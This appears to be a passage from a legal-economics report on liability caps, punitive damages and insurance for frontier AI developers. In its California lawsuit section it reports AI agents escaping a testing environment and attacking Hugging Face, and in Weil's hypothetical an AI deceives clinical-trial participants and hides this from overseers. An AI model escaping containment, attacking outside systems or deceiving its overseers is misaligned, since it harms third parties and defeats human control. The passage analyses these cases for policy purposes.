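This equivalence no longer holds under a cap. Suppose r is 0.25 because victims are certain to recover a quarter of their losses. The firm owes $125 billion, so a $200 billion cap has no effect. Now suppose r is 0.25 on average because victims have a one-in-four chance of recovering everything. When they win, the firm owes $500 billion, and the cap reduces that by $300 billion. The table shows the probability of a catastrophe for a firm that could pay $900 billion.

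| What victims can expect | No cap | $200 billion cap |
|---|---|---|
| Certain to recover everything | 0.1% | 0.25% |
| Certain to recover a quarter | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| One-in-four chance of recovering everything | 0.4% | 1% |

If victims can recover only some kinds of loss, the harm must be larger before a cap starts to matter. Doubt about whether the developer is liable at all does not raise this threshold. If a single lawsuit would decide all the claims, for example, the $20 billion cap still binds at a harm of $20 billion, but only if the victims win.

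The two problems also differ when care limits the damage. The next table returns to the earlier choice between a basic and a better shutdown system for an AI agent that could do $150 billion of damage. It shows the firm's total expected cost under strict liability, in billions of dollars.

| System | Certain liability, no cap | 50% chance of liability, no cap | Certain liability, $110 billion cap | 50% chance of liability, $110 billion cap |
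|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 | 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.55 |
| Basic | 1.20 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 0.70 |
| Better | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

With no cap, the firm buys the better system if liability is certain and the basic one if it has a 50 percent chance of escaping liability. The $110 billion cap doesn't change its choice when liability is certain, but if the firm also has a 50 percent chance of escaping liability, it buys no system at all.

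Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan also find that the two problems can offset each other when a firm spends too much on care because the money would otherwise go to claimants. If a firm has just enough money to pay for both the best level of care and the harm, and the chance of an accident at that level is 20 percent, an 83 percent chance of liability would bring its care back to the best level. If the chance of an accident were 0.1 percent, the chance of liability would have to be about 99.9 percent, so the offset hardly matters for rare catastrophes.

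A negligence rule can lead firms to take due care even when some harms don't lead to lawsuits. In the $500 billion example, a firm that could pay in full would take due care as long as careless firms had at least a 37 percent chance of being held liable. As with insolvency, negligence loses this advantage if a careless firm can escape liability by showing that the accident would have happened anyway.

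### Weil's proposal to charge for near misses

Some catastrophes would be too large for any court to make a developer pay for. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes making developers pay for that risk earlier, through punitive damages. Courts would award these when an AI system caused a small harm in a way that suggested it could easily have caused a catastrophe.

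In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives and pressures people into taking part, and hides this from its overseers. The drug injures 100 participants, who lose $100,000 each, or $10 million in total. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive another $20 million.

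The $2 billion award is enough only if every deployment this risky leads to a lawsuit like this one. If only one in ten did, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for creating a $2 billion risk. The award would have to be $20 billion for the expected payment to equal the risk.

Weil accepts that the proposal depends on how often near misses happen. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a catastrophe 1,000 times larger than the most a court could collect in one case. If there are only ten, punitive damages against a developer able to pay $200 billion can cover a catastrophe of up to $2 trillion, an eighth of the estimated cost of COVID-19.

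Near misses might also be a poor guide to the risk of catastrophe. Weil notes that a more capable system might behave well until it had a chance to cause greater harm. The cheapest way to prevent small harms may also do little to prevent catastrophes, so the developer could pay less without becoming much safer.

Existing law is another obstacle, because punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which victims of AI accidents could seldom prove. Ramakrishnan is more optimistic, and thinks a developer that released a dangerous model while admitting it couldn't reduce the risk would expose itself to punitive damages. A legislature could also remove the malice or recklessness requirement.

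It could not remove the constitutional limits so easily. The award in Weil's example is 200 times the compensation, and in 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten times or more would be constitutional. At nine times the compensation, the punitive damages would be $90 million. The precedent that best supports Weil is a 1993 case. The Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But that was potential harm to the company that sued. In 2007, the Court ruled that a jury may not punish a defendant for harm to people outside the case, and nearly all the victims of a catastrophe would be outside it.

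Juries would also have to estimate the risk of something that has never happened. If one expert put the risk in the clinical trial case at 0.02 percent and another at 2 percent, the award could range from $200 million to $20 billion. Weil replies that regulators need such estimates too, and that juries would make theirs after seeing how the system failed. This is a fair answer to anyone who prefers regulation. Weil also argues that individual errors matter little if juries are right on average, but it would be hard to tell whether they were.

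The most worrying objection to Weil's proposal follows from a general point Ramakrishnan makes about liability. Records of a model's dangers help plaintiffs prove that the developer knew about them, so the prospect of punitive damages discourages companies from testing for risks and disclosing them. The proposal would make each recorded near miss much more expensive.

### What a cap does to punitive damages

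A cap that covers punitive damages can reduce what a developer pays even when the harm from an accident is far smaller than the cap. In the clinical trial case, the participants lost only $10 million, but a $1 billion cap would cut the total award from $2.01 billion to $1 billion.

Suppose a firm that can pay $100 billion could cause a $500 billion catastrophe. Suppose also that ten near misses happen for every catastrophe, that each does little harm, and that taking more care reduces the likelihood of both by the same proportion. Without a cap, courts could award $40 billion for each near miss. Ten such awards plus the $100 billion the firm would lose in a catastrophe total $500 billion, so the firm would face liability equal to the full harm for each catastrophe it risks.

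| Rule | Amount at stake per catastrophe | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No punitive damages, no cap | $100 billion | 0.5% |
| No punitive damages, $20 billion cap | $20 billion | 2% |
| Punitive damages, no cap | $500 billion | 0.1% |
| Punitive damages, $20 billion cap on all damages | $220 billion | 0.23% |
| Punitive damages, $20 billion cap on compensation only | $500 billion | 0.1% |

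In the last row, courts make up for the cap by raising each near-miss award to $48 billion. When the cap covers punitive damages too, a catastrophe is more than twice as likely, but still much less likely than under the same cap with no punitive damages. With 24 or more near misses for every catastrophe, awards of $20 billion would be enough to make up for the cap, and it would not reduce care.

Weil opposes capping liability for frontier AI on the model of the Price-Anderson Act. Weil argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so liability there can focus on compensating victims. Nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI safe, so in Weil's view its developers need to bear the risk of the worst outcomes.

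### California's suit against OpenAI

The closest thing to a near miss happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California alleges in its complaint that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or data. The direct harm was therefore small compared with what agents that can break into outside systems might have done.

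California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, after the Hugging Face hack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. It relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and its law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights the public shares. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

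The state wants court orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices and abate the nuisance. It also wants the company to pay civil penalties, return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the violations. It is not suing for compensatory or punitive damages, so the case will not directly test Weil's proposal. The state avoids some of the barriers that victims face because it can seek penalties without proving how much any particular person lost.

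The penalties could be trivial or very large, depending on how a court counts violations. The law allows up to $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. OpenAI told state investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each defendant, the maximum would be $400,000. If it instead counted one violation by each defendant for each of a million misled users, the maximum would be $5 billion. In an earlier case about pelvic mesh implants, California courts imposed about $302 million in penalties on Johnson & Johnson by counting each misleading communication as a violation.

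Abatement can be expensive too. A California court ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion to remove lead paint from homes, though they later settled for $305 million. A statute that capped only "damages" might leave abatement payments and penalties unlimited, as the Oil Pollution Act's cap left BP's cleanup costs and fines unlimited.

Xinhua also reports that the state alleges OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents. If true, this supports Ramakrishnan's worry about disclosure, since outsiders can't sue over near misses they never hear about.

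Florida is trying more traditional claims. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state's June suit includes negligence and strict liability claims and seeks damages, along with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General (2026) also wants to hold Altman personally liable. Limited liability would not protect him from a judgment for his own wrongdoing, so winning that claim could give the state a source of payment besides the company. But Florida's case concerns harm to ChatGPT's users, while California's concerns an attack on an outside company.

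California's lawsuit against OpenAI has barely begun, with no public report of a ruling or of a formal answer from OpenAI in court as of early December 2026. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes a newsletter in which Attorney General Rob Bonta repeated the accusation that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety."

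## The share of expected liability a cap removes

A developer deciding how much to spend on safety doesn't know how large an accident it might cause, and many possible accidents are too small for a cap to matter. The amount by which a $20 billion cap reduces liability on average depends on how often harm exceeds $20 billion, and by how much.

### Expected payment as an area

Suppose a firm pays for the whole of any harm up to a limit L. Divide that limit into slices of $1 billion. The firm pays the first slice after almost any serious accident, but it pays the fiftieth in full only if the harm reaches $50 billion. The expected cost of each slice is roughly $1 billion times the probability that the harm is large enough to reach it. Adding up very thin slices gives the expected payment per accident:

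Expected payment = ∫ P(h > x) dx, from x = 0 to x = L

On a graph of the probability that the harm exceeds each amount, this is the area under the curve from zero to L. The limit is W without a cap, and K with a cap below W. A cap therefore removes the area between K and W. (If courts award only part of the harm, the same calculation applies to payable liability.)

### Heavy tails and the Pareto distribution

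A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. A few extreme events can then account for much of the total. Human height has no such tail, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average person, but one earthquake can do a thousand times as much damage as another.

The Pareto distribution is the simplest heavy-tailed model. If the smallest harm is $1 billion and x is in billions of dollars, then

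P(h > x) = x^(−α), for x of at least 1

Here α is the tail index, and a lower α means a heavier tail. Harms above $100 billion are 32 times as rare as harms above $10 billion if α is 1.5, ten times as rare if α is 1, and five times as rare if α is 0.7.

If α is 1 or less, the average harm is infinite. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, take up the obvious objection that the world contains only a finite amount of money. They answer that such models often fit real losses better than the alternatives, and that imposing an upper bound can give varying or misleading results. A firm's expected payment is finite in any case, because the firm cannot pay more than L. In billions of dollars, it is

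1 + (1 − L^(1−α))/(α − 1)

or 1 + ln L when α = 1. The table compares a firm that can pay $100 billion with the same firm under a $20 billion cap.

| Tail index (α) | Expected payment without a cap | Expected payment with the cap | Share removed by the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $2.80 billion | $2.55 billion | 9% |
| 1 | $5.61 billion | $4.00 billion | 29% |
| 0.7 | $10.94 billion | $5.85 billion | 46% |

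These shares depend on the smallest harm counted. If it were $100 million instead of $1 billion, the cap would remove 20 percent of the expected payment at α = 1, because more of the total would come from accidents with harm below the cap.

### How much insolvency has already removed

To compare the cap with insolvency, we need the expected harm, which requires an upper bound when α is 1 or less. The next table counts any harm above $10 trillion as $10 trillion.

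| Tail index (α) | Expected harm | Removed by insolvency | Removed further by the cap | Left for the firm to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $2.98 billion | 6% | 8% | 86% |
| 1 | $10.2 billion | 45% | 16% | 39% |
| 0.7 | $50.5 billion | 78% | 10% | 12% |

Insolvency accounts for a larger share of the unpaid harm when the tail is heavier. At α = 0.7, the capped firm leaves 88 percent of the expected harm unpaid, and the cap accounts for only about a ninth of that shortfall. At α = 1.5, the cap accounts for more of the shortfall than insolvency does.

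Caps matter even when tails are heavy. In dollars, the cap removes about $5.1 billion per accident at α = 0.7 and only $0.25 billion at α = 1.5. The cap's effect looks minor in the last row because the harm nobody could pay for is so large.

The shares of expected harm also depend on the upper bound, and $10 trillion is less than the estimated cost of COVID-19 to the United States alone. With a bound of $100 trillion and α = 0.7, insolvency would leave 89 percent of the expected harm unpaid and the cap another 5 percent. The cap would still remove 46 percent of what the firm expected to pay, since that figure does not depend on harms larger than the firm could pay for.

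### Why the average can mislead

The average is the right measure for a precaution that makes accidents of every size less likely by the same proportion. Many precautions affect some accidents more than others. Blocking requests for help with biological weapons, for example, would do nothing about faulty code.

A safeguard that prevents only harms above $100 billion saves the firm $100 billion per accident prevented without the cap and $20 billion with it. The cap therefore cuts the firm's reward for the safeguard by 80 percent. This holds for any tail index α, because α determines how often such accidents happen, which scales both expected savings by the same factor.

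| What the safeguard prevents | Cut in the firm's reward, α = 1.5 | α = 1 | α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only harms below $20 billion | None | None | None |
| The same share of all harms | 9% | 29% | 46% |
| Only harms above $20 billion | 53% | 62% | 67% |
| Only harms above $100 billion | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Suppose the firm has a 10 percent chance each year of an accident costing at least $1 billion, and α is 1. A general safeguard that halves the chance of every accident saves the firm about $280 million a year in expected damages, or $200 million with the cap. A safeguard against harms above $100 billion saves it $100 million a year, or $20 million with the cap. If each safeguard costs $40 million a year, the firm buys both without the cap but only the general one with it. The second safeguard, on its own, would spare the public about $560 million a year in expected harm. The average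 reduction of 29 percent in the firm's expected liability doesn't show that the firm would drop this safeguard.

### Earlier attempts to value a cap

Economists have used the same integral to value the caps on nuclear operators' liability. *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price‐Anderson Liability Limit* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1990) fits the curve to the premium for the first $160 million of insurance and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's estimate of the probability of a worst-case accident, because there was no record of large American accidents from which to estimate it. The paper values the cap at $60 million per reactor per year before 1982, and at $22 million after Congress raised the limit from $560 million to $7 billion in 1988.

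Heyes and Liston-Heyes report a correction that cut these figures to $13.3 million and $2.3 million. The insurer paid the first $160 million of any accident, however large, so the premium already reflected part of the risk of a catastrophe. Dubin and Rothwell had assumed that the insurer paid only for accidents costing less than $160 million.

The Canadian calculation shows that premiums are a poor guide to the expected damage from the worst accidents. A reactor at the Darlington plant in Ontario paid C$125,000 a year for insurance up to the C$75 million cap. After subtracting the insurer's costs and profit, this implied expected payments of C$87,500 a year. Heyes and Liston-Heyes combined this figure with ten expert views of the worst accident. Expected damage ranged from C$0.56 million to about C$146 million a year, so the operator's share ranged from about a sixth to less than 0.1%.

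In a 2002 article in *Regulation*, Heyes called both sets of American estimates "at best, unreliable." The method assumes that someone at the insurance company knows the true risk and has set the premium accordingly, but Heyes doubted that anyone there knew it. Inferring the risk of AI catastrophes from the price of ordinary AI insurance would have the same weakness.

### Estimates of the tail index

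With enough past losses, researchers can estimate α directly. The Hill estimator, a common method, uses only the largest losses. It divides each of them by the smallest in that group, takes the logarithms of the results, averages them, and divides 1 by the average. Another method fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold.

*Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) gives the most relevant recent estimate. The researchers used a language model to search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 for cyber events that had hit more than one organization, and found over 150. Their fitted curve implies an α of about 0.74. They estimate that an event causing around $200 billion in losses, 100 times the largest in their period, would happen once every 206 years on average. The estimates behind that average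 had a standard deviation of 621 years, about three times the average.

Henderson and colleagues measured each event by its number of victims because insurance records did not give the full losses. Victim counts are a reasonable substitute, since all four events known to have cost about $1 billion or more ranked in the top ten by victims. But they could make the tail look too heavy if the loss per victim is smaller in larger events. If ten times as many victims meant only six times the loss, the tail index for losses would be about 0.95.

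*Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) found even heavier tails in losses at individual companies, with typical tail index estimates below 0.5. Its database contained more than 132,000 cyber events, but fewer than 3 percent had the loss and company data needed for the analysis. Companies may be more likely to disclose some kinds of loss than others, so the sample could be unrepresentative.

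Chen and Wang's review includes estimates of α for banks' operational losses, such as those from fraud, errors and system failures. The estimates for eight lines of business ranged from 0.7 to 1.2. Six were below 1, but only two were low enough to rule out a value of 1 with 95 percent confidence.

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) compiled 174 nuclear incidents in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, counting each death as a $6 million loss. Fukushima accounted for nearly 60 percent of the total damage. They estimated α at 0.5 to 0.6 from the 59 events since 1980 that cost more than $20 million. They also found signs that the largest accidents were bigger than a power law with this α would predict, perhaps because accidents run out of control once they pass a certain point.

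In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) studied 72 epidemics since 429 BC. Their estimate, which accounts for the fact that a disease cannot kill more people than are alive, implies an α of about 0.62. This α describes deaths, so it applies to economic losses only if they grow in proportion to deaths.

| Type of loss | Estimated α | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber events with several victims | 0.74 | Over 150 events, measured by victims (Henderson and colleagues) |
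| Cyber losses at single companies | Typically below 0.5 | 3,792 losses (Malavasi and colleagues) |
| Banks' operational losses | 0.7–1.2 | Eight lines of business (Chen and Wang) |
| Nuclear accidents | 0.5–0.6 | 59 events above $20 million (Wheatley and colleagues) |
| Epidemics | 0.62 | About 25 events above 200,000 deaths (Cirillo and Taleb) |

Nobody has a comparable estimate for AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) says only that losses from AI agents could become heavy-tailed. By its rough index, harmful incidents per unit of AI use fell by about 80 percent between 2023 and 2025, but the worst incidents became more costly. In 2022, an airline's chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025, a solar company was suing Google over false AI-generated claims that the company said had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Three providers supply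 the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, so one defect could also cause losses at many companies at once.

These are reasons to expect a heavy tail, but they don't establish how heavy it is. An α between about 0.6 and 1 is a sensible starting point for AI cyber accidents, by analogy with the other cyber estimates, but there is no good analogy for an AI system that escapes control.

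### How much the small samples matter

Cirillo and Taleb's standard error implies a 95 percent range for α of roughly 0.4 to 1.7. Because of this statistical uncertainty alone, the $20 billion cap could remove as much as 64 percent or as little as 5 percent of the expected payment of a firm able to pay $100 billion.

The Pareto curve may also be wrong. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalyzed the same epidemics and found that a lognormal distribution, which has a finite average, fits them equally well. A Pareto tail adequately described only the 21 deadliest. The estimate of α also kept rising as Corral raised the threshold, when it should have stabilized. Henderson and colleagues could not rule out a lognormal curve for cyber events either.

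The choice of curve matters more for insolvency than for the cap. Two curves that fit the same historical data can give similar estimates for harms of $20 billion to $100 billion but very different estimates for harms of $10 trillion. Only the first range affects how much this cap reduces the expected payment.

A short record without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the tail is light. If α were 1, there would still be a 61 percent chance that none of 50 accidents costing at least $1 billion each would exceed $100 billion. If α were 1.5, the chance would be 95 percent. There is no record of even one AI accident costing $1 billion or more.

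### Would a cap above $200 billion add any care?

Trout thinks spending on safety against heavy-tailed risks probably responds little to the amount at stake, and therefore claims that a cap much above $200 billion would reduce activity without adding care.

If a firm can pay no more than $200 billion, a cap above that amount would not make it take more care, because it could not pay the extra liability. For the same reason, the higher cap would not reduce the firm's activity, unless the law also required the firm to buy more insurance.

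The next table shows the effect of raising the cap from $200 billion to $900 billion for a firm that can pay $900 billion. It assumes strict liability and, as in the earlier examples, that each extra dollar spent on care cuts the remaining risk by the same proportion. Under these assumptions, as long as the firm takes some care, the probability of an accident is inversely proportional to the expected payment per accident.

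| Tail index (α) | Increase in expected payment per accident | Fall in the probability of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3% | 3% |
| 1 | 24% | 19% |
| 0.7 | 67% | 40% |

For general precautions, Trout's claim is nearly right if α is 1.5 and wrong if it is 0.7. This is a problem for the argument, which assumes a heavy tail, because the heavier the tail, the more a higher cap adds to the firm's expected payment.

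The claim is weaker for safeguards against the largest harms. If a safeguard prevents only harms above $900 billion, raising the cap multiplies the firm's financial benefit from it by 4.5, whatever α is. Lowering the annual probability of such a harm by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth $200 million to the firm under the lower cap and $900 million under the higher one. Trout is right only if few useful precautions cost between those two amounts.

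Some of the most important precautions may cost more than either amount. In the earlier example, the owners lost $8 billion by delaying three months to get the same reduction in risk, so they would not wait under either cap. But better protection against model theft, or a more isolated testing environment, could plausibly cost a few hundred million dollars.

The history of nuclear power offers some support for Trout's doubts. Wheatley and colleagues found that after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the median damage from accidents above $20 million fell from $283 million to $77 million, but the tail became heavier. They suggest that better safety controls may suppress small accidents without stopping the largest. More complete reporting of small accidents could also explain part of the change. Many operators had capped liability, so we cannot tell from their record how they would have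 handled the risk of the largest accidents if they had more to lose. In the *Regulation* article, Heyes thought it logically clear that greater liability would make operators work harder to prevent catastrophes, but found almost no hard evidence either way.

Trout's prediction about activity depends mostly on insurance. Suppose again that the firm has a 10 percent chance each year of an accident costing at least $1 billion. If it took no extra care, raising the cap from $200 billion to $900 billion would add about $150 million a year to its expected damages at α = 1, and about $930 million at α = 0.7. A company worth $900 billion could probably pay the extra $150 million without abandoning many projects. A law requiring it to insure the full $900 billion would cost it far more. Trout and colleagues explain that insurers must hold much larger reserves against rare, enormous losses than against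 frequent, small ones with the same average cost.

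## Fixed caps and caps scaled to the firm

A lawmaker can set the same cap for every developer or make the cap rise with the size of the firm. The table compares a fixed cap of $20 billion with a scaled cap of 20 percent of each firm's payment ceiling.

| Payment ceiling | Maximum payment, fixed cap | Cut | Maximum payment, scaled cap | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $5 billion | 0% | $1 billion | 80% |
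| $100 billion | $20 billion | 80% | $20 billion | 80% |
| $900 billion | $20 billion | 98% | $180 billion | 80% |

The scaled cap gives the smallest firm protection that the fixed cap does not, even though scaling looks fairer. After a $3 billion accident, that firm would pay in full under the fixed cap but only $1 billion under the scaled one. The fixed cap instead protects the largest firm, which would pay only $20 billion after a $90 billion disaster, compared with the whole $90 billion under the scaled cap.

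The next table shows how this changes the chance of a $500 billion catastrophe under strict liability. It uses the version of the earlier example in which safety is ten times cheaper.

| Payment ceiling | No cap | Fixed cap | Scaled cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| $100 billion | 0.05% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| $900 billion | 0.01% | 0.25% | 0.03% |

With one firm of each size, the public would be in more danger under the scaled cap, because the smallest firm stops spending on safety. This assumes that a $5 billion firm can cause as large a catastrophe as a $900 billion one, which is plausible if the smaller firm has a powerful model that could help someone make a biological weapon. If the smaller firm's products could do at most $1 billion of harm, neither cap would affect it.

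A law could set the cap at $20 billion or 20 percent of the developer's payment ceiling, whichever is higher. The smallest firm would then get no protection beyond what insolvency already gives it, and the largest would still have $180 billion at stake. But nobody knows a developer's exact ceiling, so a real statute would have to use something easier to measure.

### The Price-Anderson Act

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to encourage private investment in nuclear power. The Act limits what the industry owes the public after an accident and makes the industry arrange to pay up to that limit. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two sources of money:

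- **Site insurance.** Each plant site must have $500 million of private liability insurance, the most available on the market.
- **The industry pool.** If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all the large reactors in the country share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. They pay these "retrospective premiums" only after an accident.

With 95 reactors in the pool, the total is about $15.5 billion. A 5 percent surcharge can raise each reactor's payment to $165.9 million and the total to about $16.3 billion. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators' Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026) gives a total of $15.35 billion before the surcharge because it counts only 94 reactors. The 95th is a closed reactor at San Onofre in California that still takes part in the pool, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance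 and Disaster Relief*.

Victims could wait a long time for the money, because owners pay no more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year. At that rate, collecting everything from the pool would take more than six years. Once payouts pass 15 percent of the funds, a federal court must approve a plan for which claims are paid first.

If the damage exceeds the limit, Congress decides whether to provide more, and the Act does not specify where the money would come from. Congress has extended the government's authority to cover new reactors five times, most recently in 2024. That extension runs to the end of 2065, and reactors that already have coverage keep it for as long as they operate.

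No American accident has ever needed the industry pool. The most expensive, at Three Mile Island, led to about $71 million in payments.

A careless operator would lose far less than the Price-Anderson Act's $16.3 billion total. An owner with one reactor would pay at most $165.9 million into the pool, about 1 percent of the total, and would pay the same after an accident at someone else's plant. If the accident were at its own plant, it would also lose the reactor, which is probably the greater worry. A law that made one AI developer pay the first $16.3 billion alone would be much stricter than the Act.

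Critics call the limit a subsidy because it spares the industry part of the cost of the worst accidents. Supporters answer that victims have an assured source of money, which ordinary lawsuits might not provide as quickly or at all. Both sides have a point, but the assured money comes from the compulsory funding, not from the limit.

Germany, Japan and Switzerland require nuclear power plant operators to have insurance or other security, but do not cap their liability. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency reports that the required amount is €2.5 billion in Germany, ¥120 billion in Japan and €1.2 billion in Switzerland. This weakens Trout's argument that AI developers need a cap to keep insurance premiums affordable. A law could limit how much insurance a developer must buy and still require the developer to pay any damages above that amount from its own assets.

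### Limits that rise with physical size

Some liability limits depend on the size of a reactor or ship, which gives a rough idea of the damage it could do. India adopted this approach for nuclear power in its SHANTI Act (summarized as a bill in PRS Legislative Research's *Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Bill, 2025*). The old law set a single limit of ₹15 billion (about $170 million) for all reactors with a heat output of at least 10 megawatts. Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act* lists five new limits, from ₹1 billion for reactors of up to 150 megawatts to ₹30 billion for those above 3,600 megawatts. The government pays for any damage beyond the limit.

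The limit rose only for the very largest reactors. India's 24 reactors have a total capacity of 7,943 megawatts, according to World Nuclear News' *India's nuclear-focused SHANTI Bill completes legislative process*, so the average one generates about 330 megawatts of electricity and roughly three times as much heat. The limit for a reactor of that size fell by half, to ₹7.5 billion.

International shipping law combines a minimum with a scale. For deaths and injuries, the owner of a ship of up to 2,000 tons owes at most 3.02 million special drawing rights (SDR), according to the UN's shipping agency, IMO (2015). An SDR is an International Monetary Fund unit worth roughly $1.40. The Indonesian ship classification society BKI lists the additions for larger ships:

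- 1,208 SDR for each ton from 2,001 to 30,000
- 906 SDR for each ton from 30,001 to 70,000
- 604 SDR for each ton above 70,000

A 100,000-ton ship has a limit of about 91 million SDR. It is 50 times as large as a 2,000-ton ship, but its limit is only 30 times as high.

The US Oil Pollution Act scales its liability limits to size for vessels but not for offshore drilling facilities. Since 2023, the owner of a large double-hulled tanker has owed at most the higher of about $2,500 per ton or about $21.5 million for cleanup and damages combined. Offshore facilities of any size have the same limit, which BOEM, the federal offshore energy agency, raised to $167.8 million in 2023. That limit doesn't apply to cleanup costs, which remain uncapped.

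Any threshold can produce odd results for projects just below it. Under the Price-Anderson Act, reactors of less than 100 megawatts of electrical capacity pay nothing into the industry pool. NuScale has designed a plant with up to six 77-megawatt reactors, for a total of up to 462 megawatts. According to the Congressional Research Service, one insurance policy of no more than $74 million would cover the whole plant, and the government would pay for further damage up to a limit of $560 million. Whatever NuScale's reasons for choosing that size, a liability law with a threshold for training compute would give AI developers a reason to stay just below it.

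### What an AI cap could be based on

The EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for developers of general-purpose AI models that break its rules. For a developer with annual revenue of $68 billion, Anthropic's rate in the third quarter of 2026, the maximum would be about $2 billion. Victims do not receive these fines, and the fines do not limit the damages victims can claim.

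The table compares five possible yardsticks for a cap on damages.

| Yardstick | How well it tracks what the firm could lose | How a firm could lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Poorly for start-ups, whose value depends on future sales | Sell through partners and record only part of the price |
| Assets | Well for cash, badly for trained models and future profits | Pay out cash, or lease data centers instead of owning them |
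| Market value | Best of the five before an accident, but it can change quickly | Difficult if listed; a private firm can influence the terms of its funding rounds |
| Training compute | Poorly, because a firm can rent computers | Train on the outputs of a stronger model |
| Number of users | Poorly, because many users pay nothing | Supply the model through resellers or let people download it |

A cap based on revenue can differ widely between firms with similar technology. A cap equal to one year's revenue would be $68 billion for Anthropic, about a third of its cash. For Mistral in mid-2025, it would have been about $30 million, or 0.5 percent of investors' valuation of the company. Revenue also depends on accounting choices. Nearly half of Anthropic's sales go through cloud companies' marketplaces, and a firm selling this way may record either the customer's full payment or only what it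 keeps after the marketplace takes its share.

A cap based on the assets in a firm's accounts would be too low for a developer whose most valuable asset is a model it trained itself. It would also reward the firm for holding less cash or splitting itself into smaller companies.

A law that scaled the cap to a firm's market value would need to use the value before the accident. The 1851 shipping law that Transocean invoked after Deepwater Horizon generally limits a shipowner's liability to the ship's value after the accident, plus its earnings from the voyage. An owner whose ship sinks may therefore owe very little.

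One day's share price would also be an unreliable basis for the cap. The jump in Anthropic's shares on their first day of trading would have raised a cap of 20 percent of market value by more than $40 billion. An average over the previous year would be steadier. At a market value of $1.5 trillion, the cap would be $300 billion. That is more than Anthropic's cash, so the cap would have an effect only if much of the business survived the accident.

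Training compute is the closest AI equivalent to a ship's tonnage. Kierans and colleagues explain that the EU AI Act presumes a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Compute may give some idea of how dangerous a model is, but a start-up that owns almost nothing can rent enough computers for one large training run, and a compute-based cap could easily exceed what it could pay. As training methods improve, developers can also build equally dangerous models with less compute, so the cap for a given level of danger would fall unless lawmakers updated the formula.

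The EU AI Act also presumes that a model has a large market impact once it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The number of users helps predict how far a faulty update would spread, but one user is enough to carry out a biological attack. Nobody can reliably count the people who run a downloaded model on their own computers. A cap based on known users could therefore reward a developer for giving up control of its model by letting people download it.

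For a listed developer, the most sensible cap would scale with the average market value of the whole corporate group and have a fixed minimum. Start-ups do not need a separate, lower cap, because insolvency already limits what they can lose.

### Caps that lapse after serious misconduct

A law can remove a cap for firms that behave badly enough, as the Oil Pollution Act does for gross negligence and for breaking safety regulations. Shipowners' limits are harder to break. According to Chambers and Partners' *Increase in the limits under the 1996 LLMC PROTOCOL*, owners lose the limit only if they personally intended the loss or acted recklessly, knowing that it would probably result. The Price-Anderson limit applies however careless the operator was.

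A firm that can lose its liability cap may take more care in order to keep it. The firm with a $100 billion ceiling illustrates this in the original $500 billion example, where safety is more expensive.

| Cap | Safety spending | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.69 billion | 0.5% |
| $20 billion, never lapses | $0 | 2% |
| $20 billion, lapses if the firm spends less than $350 million | $0.35 billion | 1% |
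| $20 billion, lapses if the firm spends less than $1.1 billion | $1.1 billion | 0.2% |

In the last row, the firm is more careful than it would be with no cap, because it must meet the standard to keep the cap. It would give up the cap only if the standard required more than about $1.15 billion in safety spending.

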